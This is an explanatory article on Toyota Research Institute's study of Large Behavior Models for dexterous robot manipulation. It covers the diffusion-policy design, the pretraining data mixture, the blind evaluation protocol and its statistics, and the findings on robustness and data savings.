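# Toyota Research Institute's "A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models": how the study tested robot pretraining and what it found

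## What was compared: the question, the models and the data

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by Jose Barreiros, Andrew Beaulieu and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute (TRI), tests whether a robot handles a given manual task better if the network controlling it has first trained on hundreds of other tasks. The belief that it does has drawn a great deal of investment into robotics since 2023. The team ran 1,800 rollouts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from a set starting scene to success, failure or timeout. The people who ran the real rollouts did not know which network was in control.

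Barreiros and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 7 July 2025. A revised version (DOI 10.1126/scirobotics.aea6201) appeared in *Science Robotics* in April 2026 (volume 11, issue 113), according to Feeder's *AAAS* feed. The team put the rollout-by-rollout results behind nearly all its plots on Dryad, a public data repository, as *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026, version of 7 April), so readers can rerun the statistical comparisons.

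### Copying demonstrations

In robotics, a policy is the trained network that turns camera images, the robot's own position readings and an instruction into motions. The most common way to train one for dexterous work is behavior cloning. A person carries out the task many times by steering the robot's arms remotely, while a computer records the camera images and the arms' movements. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network until its output for a given set of images is close to the motion the person made at that point. With hundreds to thousands of demonstrations, the method can handle cloth, glass, shiny metal and tasks that need two arms working together, all of which are too difficult for hand-written controllers.

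Its weakness is that the network learns what to do only in situations resembling the recordings. If the gripper drifts slightly off the recorded paths, the camera images no longer resemble the training data, the next motion is likely to be worse, and the robot drifts further. New lighting or an unfamiliar mug can cause the same problem from the first frame. Barreiros and colleagues call policies trained on one task brittle for this reason.

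The hope is that broader training will help. A network that has trained on many objects, rooms and motions will meet fewer situations that are entirely new to it, and may learn general skills, such as grasping a handle, that carry over. Language models are the obvious precedent. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the journalist Lee (2026) traces the present boom to RT-2, a Google model from July 2023. Google started with a large network already trained on text and images from the web, then used more than 130,000 demonstrations to train it to output robot motions. The robot could pick up a Coke can and move it toward a photo of Taylor Swift, who was not in the robot data. Boston Dynamics, which trains its humanoid robot Atlas partly on TRI's data, wrote that evidence is steadily growing in favor of policies trained on many tasks over specialists.

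It is hard to tell what made such systems succeed. RT-2 was far larger than its predecessor and also drew on web data, so its success does not show how much a robot gains from training on *other robot tasks*. TRI's researchers set out to measure that gain. They hypothesized that pretraining, the initial round of training on many tasks, lets a policy learn a new task from less data, improves its performance, and makes it more robust under distribution shift, meaning in test scenes that differ from the demonstrations.

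### Three policies, one architecture

TRI calls a policy trained on demonstrations of many different tasks a Large Behavior Model, or LBM. The pretrained LBM is the policy after training on the whole data mixture. For each task, the researchers made a separate finetuned LBM by training the pretrained one further on demonstrations of that task alone. The single-task baseline is a policy with the same architecture, trained on that task's demonstrations and no other robot data.

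The study tests its hypotheses by comparing the finetuned LBM with the baseline. Both are specialists trained on the same demonstrations of the task, but only the LBM was pretrained first. The study also uses the pretrained LBM without finetuning to test a more ambitious question, whether a single network can do many tasks on request as well as a specialist does each one.

The baseline, which TRI describes as trained "from scratch," starts with a good deal of general visual knowledge. Like every policy in the study, it processes images and text with CLIP, a pair of encoders already trained on a large collection of captioned pictures to match images with words. This makes the test stricter, but it also narrows what the result can mean. A gap between the two specialists measures the value of pretraining on robot data in addition to pretraining on pictures. It can't separate the effects of more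 hours, more variety and more computation, because the LBM has had all three.

### How the policy produces a motion

The policies are diffusion policies, which Chi, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Policy* (2023). Four of that paper's eight authors also co-wrote the TRI paper. Diffusion policies can learn from demonstrations in which people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to output the single motion closest to all the recordings will average them and hit the cup. A diffusion policy can produce either motion, depending on a random starting point. Chi and colleagues measured an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks from four benchmarks.

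Training begins with a recorded stretch of motion, $A_t^0$. The training program picks a noise level $k$ at random and adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_k$ of the size belonging to that level, which gives a corrupted motion $A_t^k = A_t^0 + \varepsilon_k$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the corrupted motion, the level $k$ and the observations $O_t$ (images, arm positions and instruction), and outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate:

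$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \left\| \varepsilon_k - \epsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k) \right\|_2^2$$

Training changes the network's weights $\theta$ to make this small over all the recordings and all noise levels.

On the robot there is no recorded motion to start from. The computer draws pure random noise, $A_t^K$, and cleans it up in $K$ rounds:

$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha \left( A_t^k - \gamma \, \epsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k) \right)$$

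The factors $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ vary by round on a fixed schedule. The final output, $A_t^0$, is the motion to carry out. TRI used a variant called DDIM, which adds no new randomness during the rounds, so the observations and the initial noise determine the result.

The network that estimates the noise is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It is small for a transformer, with eight blocks and an internal width of 768. One CLIP image encoder handles all the cameras and is updated during training. The CLIP text encoder stays frozen, with a trainable layer on top. The program joins their outputs to the arm and gripper readings for two successive moments, and uses the combined vector to rescale and shift each block's internal values.

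Each output covers 16 time steps, with 20 numbers per step. Each of the two arms has ten numbers: three for the gripper's position, six for its orientation and one for how wide it is open. At 10 steps a second, an output covers 1.6 seconds of motion. The robot carries out only the first eight steps, then takes new images and plans again. This lets it correct course every 0.8 seconds while planning far enough ahead to move smoothly.

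The design described above comes from the preprint. The notes to the Dryad data are less clear about which network was the default. One entry lists the U-Net, an older kind of network, while others list the transformer. Anyone reanalyzing those files should check which network each row belongs to.

### Ramen, the pretraining data

TRI's name for its pretraining mixture is Ramen. It comes to about 1,695 hours, which the team rounds to 1,700.

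| Source | Hours | Tasks | Demonstrations | Share of hours | Share of each training batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots at TRI, steered remotely | 468 | 362 | 46,063 | 28% | 48% |
| Simulated robots, steered remotely | 45 | 41 | 7,348 | 3% | 24% |
| Handheld devices | 32 | 129 | 10,851 | 2% | 5% |
| Open X-Embodiment (outside data) | about 1,150 | – | – | 68% | 23% |

The handheld devices are copies of the Universal Manipulation Interface, a portable gripper that a person operates by hand, so people can collect data without a robot. Open X-Embodiment is a public pool of recordings from many laboratories and kinds of robot. TRI took twelve datasets from it, chosen partly for their variety of objects and settings.

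The last two columns differ because the researchers did not sample the data in proportion to its length. They fixed each source's share of every training batch, the set of examples used for one adjustment of the network's weights, at proportions they found by trial. The outside recordings make up two thirds of the 1,700 hours but under a quarter of what the network trained on. Simulation's share of the training was about nine times its share of the hours. Barreiros and colleagues explain on the project page that they included simulated data so that they could test the same network both in simulation and on real robots.

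TRI reports 532 tasks for its own data, which is the sum of the three figures in the table. Because 40 tasks occur in both the real and the simulated data, the number of distinct tasks is somewhat lower.

To fit outside data from one-armed robots to a two-armed robot, the team filled in the missing arm's numbers with zeros and randomly assigned the real arm to the left or right. If an outside recording had no instruction, they added the text "do something useful". Each of TRI's own recordings has one instruction by a person and five rewordings by ChatGPT.

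This collection is large for robotics but tiny compared with what language models train on. A later TRI paper by Lin, Arora and colleagues, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, still describes LBMs' generalization as limited because the available robot data cover too little.

### How long each policy trained

| Policy | Data | Steps | Examples per step | Examples drawn in total | Learning rate |
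|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained LBM | All of Ramen | 48,000 | 2,560 | 123 million | 0.0003 |
| Finetuned LBM, real task | One task | 30,000 | 320 | 9.6 million | 0.00002 |
| Finetuned LBM, simulated task | One task | 10,000 | 320 | 3.2 million | 0.00002 |
| Single-task baseline, real task | One task | 100,000 | 320 | 32 million | 0.00002 |
| Single-task baseline, simulated task | One task | 25,000 | 320 | 8 million | 0.00002 |

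The totals count an example every time it appears. The rows for the finetuned LBM exclude its pretraining. Policies were trained for fewer steps on simulated tasks because their best versions tended to appear earlier.

TRI gave the baseline 2.5 times as many training steps on a simulated task as the finetuned LBM, and 3.3 times as many on a real one, so too little training is not an obvious explanation if the baseline loses. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, is more debatable. The baseline's transformer starts from random weights, yet TRI trained it at the low rate used for finetuning, a fifteenth of the pretraining rate. This choice is defensible because smaller batches usually go with lower rates, and the baseline's batches are an eighth the size of those used in pretraining. Someone repeating the comparison would still benefit from trying a few rates for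 the baseline.

### Robots, simulator and tasks

Each robot is a tabletop station with two Franka FR3 arms, which end in grippers with two flexible fingers. Two fixed cameras view the table, and each wrist carries two more. TRI collected data on nine stations. During collection, it changed the grippers and wrist cameras and retired the two stations with the old equipment. It ran all the real-world tests on stations with the new equipment. The cameras and arms are positioned differently on each station, so moving a policy to another station also tests its robustness.

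For simulation, the team built a benchmark on Drake, an open-source toolbox for modeling robots. The benchmark has four kitchen-themed settings: a drying rack, a shelf, a breakfast table and a kitchen. Many tasks start from scenes that look alike, so a policy has to use the instruction to know what to do. The public release, *LBM Eval*, contains 49 tasks and dates from fall 2025. The paper's results come from a snapshot made that spring, so new scores on the public version may not exactly match the published ones.

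The researchers tested the models on 24 simulated tasks and eight real ones, which they divided into seen tasks, which were in the pretraining data, and unseen tasks, which were not. Sixteen of the simulated tasks were seen and eight were unseen. Three of the unseen simulated tasks took place in settings familiar from pretraining, and the other five were longer tasks in the kitchen, a setting that does not appear in Ramen.

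The three seen tasks on real robots are short: put a kiwi in the center of the table (49 demonstrations), push a coaster to a mug (196), and turn a mug right side up (490). After years of collecting data, TRI had trouble finding real tasks that were truly new, so it designed five long ones that went beyond anything in its collection. In these, the robot clears a kitchen counter, cleans a litter box, sets a breakfast tray, installs a brake rotor on a bicycle wheel, or cuts up an apple. Each has between 229 and 533 demonstrations, all from a single station. The apple task is the longest and can take three minutes. The robot cores the apple with a corer, unsheathes a knife, halves the apple, cuts at least one half into three or more slices, wipes the knife with a cloth, sheathes it, and puts it back in a crock.

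TRI tested all three policies on the seen tasks. On the unseen tasks it compared only the finetuned LBM with the baseline, because it did not expect the pretrained LBM to manage a task it had never trained on. The unseen tasks are also a cleaner test of what training on other tasks contributes. For every seen task, Ramen includes both real and simulated demonstrations, while the baseline trains only on demonstrations from the setting it will be tested in, so the LBM gets some extra training on the seen tasks themselves.

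## How to run and score a fair comparison of robot policies

The finetuned LBM and the single-task baseline differ in their pretraining, and a fair trial must not add any other difference. This takes work on a real robot because no two rollouts start from exactly the same scene, the light changes during the day, and the scorer may hope for a particular result.

Most of TRI's protocol follows *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), a guide whose eight authors all later co-wrote the TRI study. The guide recommended written success criteria, matched starting scenes, interleaved blind trials and yes/no scoring questions, and its worked examples used roughly 17 to 28 rollouts per policy. The TRI study used larger samples, added a formal test of which policies differ, had other people rescore some rollouts, and published the disagreement rates.

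### Choosing and matching the scenes

TRI tried to make its tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time. If both policies almost always succeed, a real improvement is hard to detect. Suppose pretraining doubles a policy's odds of success. A success rate of 50% would rise to 67%, and about 134 rollouts per policy would probably be enough to detect the change (the formula is further down). A success rate of 90% would rise only to 94.7%, and detecting that change would take about 490. Many tasks turned out much easier or harder than intended. A designer can shift the success rate by changing the range of starting scenes or the number of demonstrations, so Barreiros and colleagues put more weight on the differences between policies than on the rates themselves.

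Every policy then has to face the same initial conditions, meaning the starting arrangements of objects. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies, which succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A policy tested more often from the easy arrangements would have looked far better than it was. Reusing the same arrangements also helps expose changes in the lab. After the room was reorganized, a policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts failed in all eight new ones from the same arrangements.

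TRI used 50 starting scenes for each real-world task under each test condition. To recreate a scene, the operator overlaid the live camera view on an image of the target scene and moved the objects until the two lined up. If the simulator had a version of the task, the target images came from the simulator. For the other tasks, the original demonstrator arranged new scenes with the original objects. Software warped the images so that stations with different camera positions could share them. The warp was accurate at the table surface but distorted tall objects, which could confuse the operator. Operators still sometimes misplaced an object, picked a similar but wrong one, or left one out. In simulation, a random seed recreated each scene.

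### Running the rollouts

The operators ran the trials in bundles. In each bundle, they tested every policy once from the same initial condition, in random order, and rebuilt the scene after every rollout. They moved to a new initial condition only after finishing the bundle.

If a team tests one policy on Monday and another on Tuesday, it can mistake a change in the lighting or a bumped camera for a difference between the policies. The rollouts in a bundle happen close together in time and in random order, so no policy always goes first.

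Hiding the policy's identity from the operator matters because the operator judges whether the scene matches closely enough, whether a milestone counts and when to give up, and any of these judgments could favor one policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise against letting the people who recorded the demonstrations run the evaluation, because they know how to arrange a scene to suit the robot.

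TRI told operators to end a rollout only if the robot had succeeded, behaved dangerously, got stuck in a loop, or made no progress for a while. Setting up a scene is laborious, so it made sense to give the robot time to recover from mistakes. But operators had to judge how long "a while" was, which is a good reason not to tell them which policy is running. The simulator uses fixed time limits, which complicates comparisons between simulated and real success rates.

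### Scoring and rechecking

Evaluators need to define success in writing before the trials begin. Three researchers who helped write the 2024 guide watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup above the table, and finally put it down and tip it over. Two of them called this a failure and the third a success. A criterion such as "pour the ice into the sink" doesn't settle whether this counts as a success. A better one also requires the robot to put the cup back without tipping it over.

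For the long tasks, TRI's operators also answered yes/no questions about milestones. Task completion is the fraction of milestones reached. The litter-box task has seven milestones: grasp the scoop, scoop up the waste, open the trash can with the other arm, pour the waste in, repeat until the box is clean, close the can, and put the scoop back. A robot that completes the first four and then stops scores 4/7, or 57%, but the rollout counts as a failure. The apple task has 14 milestones and the bicycle task has 13.

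Scoring milestones can change how a policy looks. In the 2024 guide, one pancake-flipping policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 rollouts, yet it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. Its failures came later, when it had to lift the pancake onto a plate. But the scores depend on how the task's designer divides the task into milestones. Each milestone has the same weight, so picking up the cloth in the apple task earns as much credit as coring the apple.

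Operators make mistakes, so TRI had a separate group of people rescore about 27% of its nearly 2,700 real-world rollouts, a total that includes earlier rounds of testing not in the published results. The reviewers disagreed with the operators about success in 2.31% of cases and about individual rubric questions in 6.25%. TRI also corrected five rollouts in which the recorded success did not match the rubric answers. The disagreement rate for success is small compared with the sampling error, and when operators don't know which policy is running, their mistakes should mostly make differences between policies harder to detect rather than favor one policy.

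### How many rollouts

The 1,800 real-world rollouts add up as follows:

| Tests | Task and condition pairs | Policies | Rollouts per policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 8 | 3 | 50 | 1,200 |
| Unseen tasks | 5 | 2 | 50 | 500 |
| Breakfast tray, LBM finetuned on 15% or 50% of the demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The eight pairs for seen tasks come from three kinds of test. TRI ran all three tasks under nominal conditions, with scenes like those in the training demonstrations, and again with unfamiliar objects and clutter. It also ran the kiwi and mug tasks on a station that supplied none of the finetuning demonstrations. The unseen tasks have results only for nominal conditions. One table in the preprint also lists a test of the kitchen-counter task on a different station, but the figures give no result for it, and the total reaches 1,800 without it.

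In simulation, TRI planned 200 rollouts per task, policy and condition. It lost 104 rollouts, or 0.2% of all those simulated, because their data failed to save. Simulated rollouts run unattended on cloud computers, while each real one needs a person to set the scene, watch and keep score. Fifty real rollouts is on the high side for robotics, where the usual range is 10 to 60, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025).

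To see what 50 rollouts can reveal, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the true success rates of two policies. The approximate number of unpaired rollouts needed per policy is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left[ p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1) \right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

For a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84. Telling 50% from 60% then requires 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385. The last column below uses the stricter threshold for comparing three policies, which is explained in the next part.

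| True success rates | Rollouts per policy, two policies | Rollouts per policy, three policies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 513 |
| 50% and 70% | about 90 | about 120 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 48 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many rollouts. By this formula, 50 rollouts are enough to detect a gap of about 26 points between two policies, or 29 points when comparing three. With 200 rollouts, the detectable gaps shrink to about 14 and 16 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic for TRI's trials because TRI used a sequential test, which needs slightly more data when it runs to its full length.

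A single policy's measured success rate is also uncertain. Snyder and colleagues give a rule of thumb for observed rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 rollouts. The 95% confidence interval is about the observed rate plus or minus $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of rollouts. That is 14 percentage points for 50 rollouts and 7 for 200. On their project page, Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

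Even 100 rollouts can be too few to tell two policies apart. Snyder and colleagues compared two public robot models, Octo and OpenVLA, at putting a carrot on a plate, and the models succeeded in 68 and 76 of 100 rollouts. None of their statistical tests could distinguish the two success rates, and they estimated that detecting a gap of this size would take about 500 rollouts.

### From counts to probabilities

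The result of a set of rollouts is a count, and the success rate behind it remains uncertain. TRI shows the uncertainty with a Bayesian calculation. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every true success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ rollouts, the probability distribution for the true rate $p$ is

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(s+1,\; n-s+1), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

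This is the posterior, and TRI's figures draw it as a violin shape that is widest at the most probable rates. For the real kiwi task, the results under nominal conditions were:

| Policy | Successes in 50 | Posterior | Central 95% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task baseline | 22 | Beta(23, 29) | 31% to 58% |
| Pretrained LBM | 10 | Beta(11, 41) | 11% to 33% |
| Finetuned LBM | 41 | Beta(42, 10) | 69% to 90% |

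The same calculation explains why the baseline's plotted success rate on the breakfast-tray task is above zero, even though it failed in all 50 rollouts. Its posterior is Beta(1, 51), which has a mean of 1/52, or 1.9%, and extends to about 6%. That range is reasonable because a policy with a true success rate of 5% would fail 50 times in a row about 8% of the time. A footnote in the preprint confirms that the observed rate was 0.

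Overlap between violin plots is a poor guide to whether two policies differ. On the kiwi task, the ranges for the baseline and the pretrained LBM overlap slightly, but an ordinary two-sample test on 22 and 10 successes gives a p-value of about 0.01. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 1% of the time. TRI therefore ran a separate hypothesis test for each pair of policies.

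### Testing which policies differ

Conventional tests, such as Barnard's exact test for two success rates, assume that the team fixed the number of rollouts beforehand and analyzes the results once. If the team instead checks after every few rollouts and stops as soon as the result is significant, each check adds another chance of a false positive. In simulations with up to 500 trials per policy, Snyder and colleagues found that running Barnard's test repeatedly in this way pushed the false-positive rate above the intended 5%.

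A sequential test lets the team check the results repeatedly as rollouts accumulate. The team first chooses a maximum number of rollouts and a total risk of a false positive. It then runs the policies in pairs, one rollout each, and keeps a running count of successes. After every pair, the team applies a rule computed in advance to decide whether to declare one policy better or continue. The rule sets the evidence needed at each step so that the risk over the whole series stays within the chosen total. If the team reaches the maximum without a decision, the test has not shown which policy is better, but this does not mean that they are equally good.

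Snyder and colleagues designed a test of this kind called STEP, which divides the total risk equally among the steps. In one of their towel-folding comparisons, the policies had success rates of 56% and 92% over 50 rollouts each, and STEP needed 19 pairs to reach a decision. Tze Leung Lai's 1988 sequential test relies on a bell-curve approximation, which works well with plenty of data and success rates near 50%, but less well near 0 or 100%. On a simulated block-stacking task where the policies succeeded 0% and 3% of the time, Lai's test needed 417 pairs and STEP needed 225. TRI reports all 50 rollouts for its real tasks, so sequential testing determined its verdicts but did not shorten its trials.

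In the 2025 preprint, Barreiros and colleagues report using Lai's test, but in their notes to the Dryad data, which accompany the 2026 journal version, they describe sequential testing with "Barnard's exact test". Read literally, that could mean they reran Barnard's test, which is a faulty practice, but the phrase probably refers to a code package called *sequentialized barnard tests*. The package contains both STEP and Lai's test, and by default it uses STEP unless the maximum exceeds 500 rollouts per policy. The verdicts in the Dryad files may therefore come from STEP, at least for single tasks, so anyone trying to reproduce a close verdict should run both tests.

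Comparing more policies also creates more chances for a false positive. With $k$ policies there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs to test, so three policies require three tests. TRI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% risk of a false positive by the number of tests, giving each of the three a threshold of 1.67%. The correction covers the comparisons within one task, and TRI did not adjust further for the number of tasks in a figure.

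Letters above the violins show the test results. Two policies are statistically distinguishable if and only if they have no letter in common. The best group gets "a". If the test separates a policy marked "a" from one marked "b" but cannot separate a third policy from either, the third is marked "ab".

Task completion needs another method, because Lai's test handles only success and failure. TRI compared the mean scores with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two means by its estimated standard error:

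$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a policy's mean score, $s^2$ is the variance of its scores and $n$ is its number of rollouts. The test assumes bell-shaped data, but milestone scores come in a few fixed steps, so the 5% limit on false positives is only approximate, though the error should be small with about 50 or more rollouts per policy. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended sequential testing to partial progress and needed up to 70% less evaluation than standard fixed-size methods. The project page for the method, *NSCORE*, includes a test on TRI's own real-robot data.

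### The kiwi and the mug

On the kiwi task, the finetuned LBM succeeded 41 times and the baseline 22 times, out of 50 rollouts each, a gap of 38 percentage points. An ordinary two-sample test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, far below the corrected threshold of 0.0167. The p-value for the gap between the baseline and the pretrained LBM is 0.01, which is also below the threshold. But a sequential test is a little stricter, and its result can depend on the order in which the successes came, so it might not separate these two. If the test separates all three policies, the finetuned LBM gets the letter "a", the baseline "b" and the pretrained LBM "c". If it can't separate the lower two, both get "b".

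On the mug task, the baseline succeeded in 42 of 50 rollouts and the finetuned LBM in 44 of 50. Under the posteriors, the finetuned LBM has about a 70% chance of being the better policy, which is weak evidence. If the true success rates were exactly the observed 84% and 88%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require nearly 1,200 rollouts per policy. The task was too easy for both policies to show much gain from pretraining, although 50 rollouts could have revealed a large loss.

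## What the trials showed about pretraining

Pretraining helped once TRI had finetuned the network on the task being tested. When results were pooled across tasks, the finetuned LBM beat the single-task baseline in every group of trials, whether on real robots or in simulation, on seen or unseen tasks, and under nominal conditions or distribution shift. Results for individual tasks were more mixed. The table shows the number of tasks on which the finetuned LBM was distinguishably better.

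| Tasks | Measure | Nominal conditions | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, real | Success rate | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Seen, simulated | Success rate | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Unseen and short, simulated | Success rate | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unseen and long, simulated | Success rate | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unseen and long, simulated | Task completion | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Unseen and long, real | Success rate | 2 of 5 | not reported |
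| Unseen and long, real | Task completion | 4 of 5 | not reported |

The five real comparisons under distribution shift are three tasks with unfamiliar objects and clutter, and two tasks on another robot station.

### Seen tasks and robustness

The two real-world wins under nominal conditions must be the kiwi and coaster tasks, since the mug task was too easy to separate the policies. In simulation, the finetuned LBM won three of the 16 seen tasks and lost one, with no detectable difference on the other 12. Three wins are more than luck would explain, since 16 tests at the 1.67% threshold would give about 0.27 false positives on average if the policies were equally good on every task. But a gap smaller than 16 points will often go undetected with 200 rollouts per policy, so pretraining may have helped or hurt a little on many of the 12.

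Distribution shift in the simulator is mostly visual. The lighting, background and some surface textures differ from the training scenes, and the cameras have slightly different positions and lenses. Success rates fell on most tasks under these changes, but the baseline's fell more. The finetuned LBM was now better on 10 of the 16 tasks, and its lead in the pooled results widened. This is the main evidence that pretraining makes a policy more robust.

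The evidence from real robots is weaker. The finetuned LBM still did better in the pooled results, both with unfamiliar objects and on another station, but it won only two of the five individual comparisons, compared with two of three under nominal conditions. With 50 rollouts per policy, a 25-point gap can easily go undetected, so we can't tell from these counts whether the advantage grew. TRI's claim that distribution shift amplifies the benefit therefore rests on simulated changes in appearance.

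The baseline also won one simulated task under distribution shift, stacking plates from a rack. The team watched the rollouts and saw generally poor performance, with no particular failure that explained the result. The baseline's win under nominal conditions has a clearer cause, described at the end of this section.

### One network for many tasks

Without finetuning, the pretrained LBM, a single network, had some success on every seen task under nominal conditions. In eight real-robot comparisons, it was indistinguishable from the specialist baseline in five and worse in three. On the mug task, for example, it succeeded in 28 of 50 rollouts and the baseline in 42. In simulation the two were about even. The pretrained LBM did better on three of the 16 tasks and worse on four under nominal conditions (an appendix to the preprint counts three losses), and better on four and worse on two under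 distribution shift.

Barreiros and colleagues partly attribute this to a weak response to language. The baseline was trained on only one task, so it can ignore the instruction. The pretrained LBM needs the instruction to choose among hundreds of tasks, and receives it through CLIP's small text encoder. The final camera images of the simulated rollouts support this explanation. In the kiwi task, the baseline always reached for the kiwi but often failed to grasp it, while the pretrained LBM often handled a different object. An error in how the training program scaled the data may also have hurt the pretrained LBM, mainly under distribution shift.

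If the small text encoder is the problem, a model that handles language better should perform better. The team mentions promising early signs from larger prototypes, and TRI's follow-up study partly tests the idea. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) built their policies on PaliGemma 2, a model with about three billion parameters already trained on images and text. They trained 89 policies and ran 58,000 simulated rollouts and 2,835 real ones.

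A larger model was not enough. After training on TRI's robot data alone, the model could no longer produce language, and its score on GQA, a test of questions about pictures, fell from 31.7 to 0.06. The remedy was co-training, or training on robot data together with other data, such as questions about images or written descriptions of videos of people. When the training data included questions about images, the GQA score rose to 57.7.

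Co-training also made the robots better at following instructions. Lin and colleagues gave them pick-and-place instructions on tables holding six to eight objects, sometimes with unfamiliar objects or indirect wording ("writing tools" for pens). The policy trained with every useful kind of extra data averaged 69.4% task completion, which they describe as a 45.3% improvement over robot data alone. They don't specify whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points, so the robot-only policy scored either about 48% or about 24%.

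On seen tasks, however, where the pretrained LBM had failed to beat the specialists, no single kind of extra data made a statistically significant difference. Perhaps a model of this size already follows familiar instructions well enough, and its remaining failures come from grasping and placing. Lin and colleagues did not compare non-finetuned policies with single-task baselines, so it is still unknown whether better language understanding would let one network match a set of specialists. Weak language understanding plausibly explains the wrong-object failures, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole shortfall.

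### Long unseen tasks

The long unseen tasks give the best evidence that training on other tasks helps. On real robots, the finetuned LBM had a distinguishably higher success rate on two of the five and higher task completion on four. In simulation, it had a higher success rate on three and higher task completion on four. Its success rate was not distinguishably lower on any of these tasks, in simulation or on real robots.

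The two measures differ because success requires every step to go right. Suppose a task has 12 milestones, as the breakfast-tray task does, and one policy reaches each milestone 70% of the time and another 80%. Their average task completion is 70% and 80%. If the milestones are independent, their success rates are $0.7^{12}$ and $0.8^{12}$, or 1.4% and 6.9%. In 50 rollouts each, the policies would succeed about once and three times, too small a difference for a statistical test to detect, while the gap in task completion would be about four standard errors. Real milestones depend on one another, so the scores vary more than this, but task completion still distinguishes policies better than success rate whenever success is rare.

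In the real trials, the finetuned LBM sometimes completed the breakfast tray, and the baseline never did. On the bicycle and apple tasks, the finetuned LBM completed at least part of the task in every rollout, while the baseline sometimes completed none of it. Task completion, which credits partial progress, is more informative than success rate about whether pretraining taught the network something useful. Success rate, which matters more to someone who needs the whole task done, was low on these tasks, as TRI had expected. In the simulated versions, it fell so much further under distribution shift that only one task of five still showed a difference between the two policies.

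The follow-up study found the same pattern on three new long tasks: packing a string bag, adding ingredients to a soup pot and putting away dishes. For each task, Lin and colleagues finetuned on 200 demonstrations and ran 30 rollouts. The policy with all the useful co-training data averaged 90.2% task completion. A policy pretrained on TRI's robot data alone came second, and one without pretraining came last. The two weaker policies failed mostly because they lacked precision, for instance when fitting a cap onto a bottle.

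### How much data pretraining saves

In the preprint's conclusion, Barreiros and colleagues write that a finetuned LBM can match a policy trained from scratch while using "3-5x less data". On the project page, they limit the claim to challenging settings that require robustness to varied conditions. The range is equivalent to 67% to 80% fewer demonstrations, so the "80 percent less" in press coverage is the top of the range.

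The evidence comes from two experiments. The first used the five long kitchen tasks in the simulator. TRI trained both kinds of policy on 15%, 50% and 100% of the 392 demonstrations for each task (about 59, 196 and 392). The finetuned LBM had higher pooled task completion at every amount, and a higher success rate at 50% and 100%. The team interpolated between the measured points to estimate that the LBM needs less than 30% of the data, or fewer than about 118 demonstrations per task, to match the baseline trained on all of it. TRI tested nothing between 15% and 50%, so the exact figure depends on the method of interpolation.

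The second experiment used the real breakfast-tray task, which has 229 demonstrations. An LBM finetuned on 15% of them, about 34, did better than the baseline trained on all 229. Taken alone, this is a reduction in data of more than 85%, above the top of TRI's range. But it comes from one task, with 50 rollouts per policy, and the notes to the Dryad data say the measure was task completion. The baseline never succeeded at this task, so the result shows that the robot got further through it with pretraining and 34 demonstrations than with 229 demonstrations and no pretraining, but not that 34 are enough to set a breakfast tray reliably.

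The preprint does not explain how the team got from these results to "3-5x". The simulated result fits the lower part of the range and the breakfast result lies above it, so the range is a fair summary of two different findings. For planning a project, it is a rough guide to long, difficult tasks on similar robots.

The saving also leaves out the demonstrations used for pretraining. On the breakfast task, pretraining saved at least 195 demonstrations. TRI's own part of Ramen contains 64,262, so at that rate it would take about 330 new tasks to make up for them. This estimate is crude, because a breakfast-tray demonstration takes longer to record than most of those in Ramen. Still, pretraining mainly benefits people who can start from a network someone else has pretrained, or who plan to teach robots a great many tasks.

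### The size of the pretraining mixture

TRI also varied the amount of pretraining data. It trained LBMs on four mixtures: all of Ramen, TRI's own data without the outside recordings, half of the tasks in TRI's own data, and a quarter of those tasks. It then finetuned each LBM on 0%, 15%, 50% or 100% of the demonstrations for the same five kitchen tasks. TRI ran each policy 200 times on each task, which gave 1,000 rollouts per plotted point. It compared the policies by task completion because success was too rare to distinguish them.

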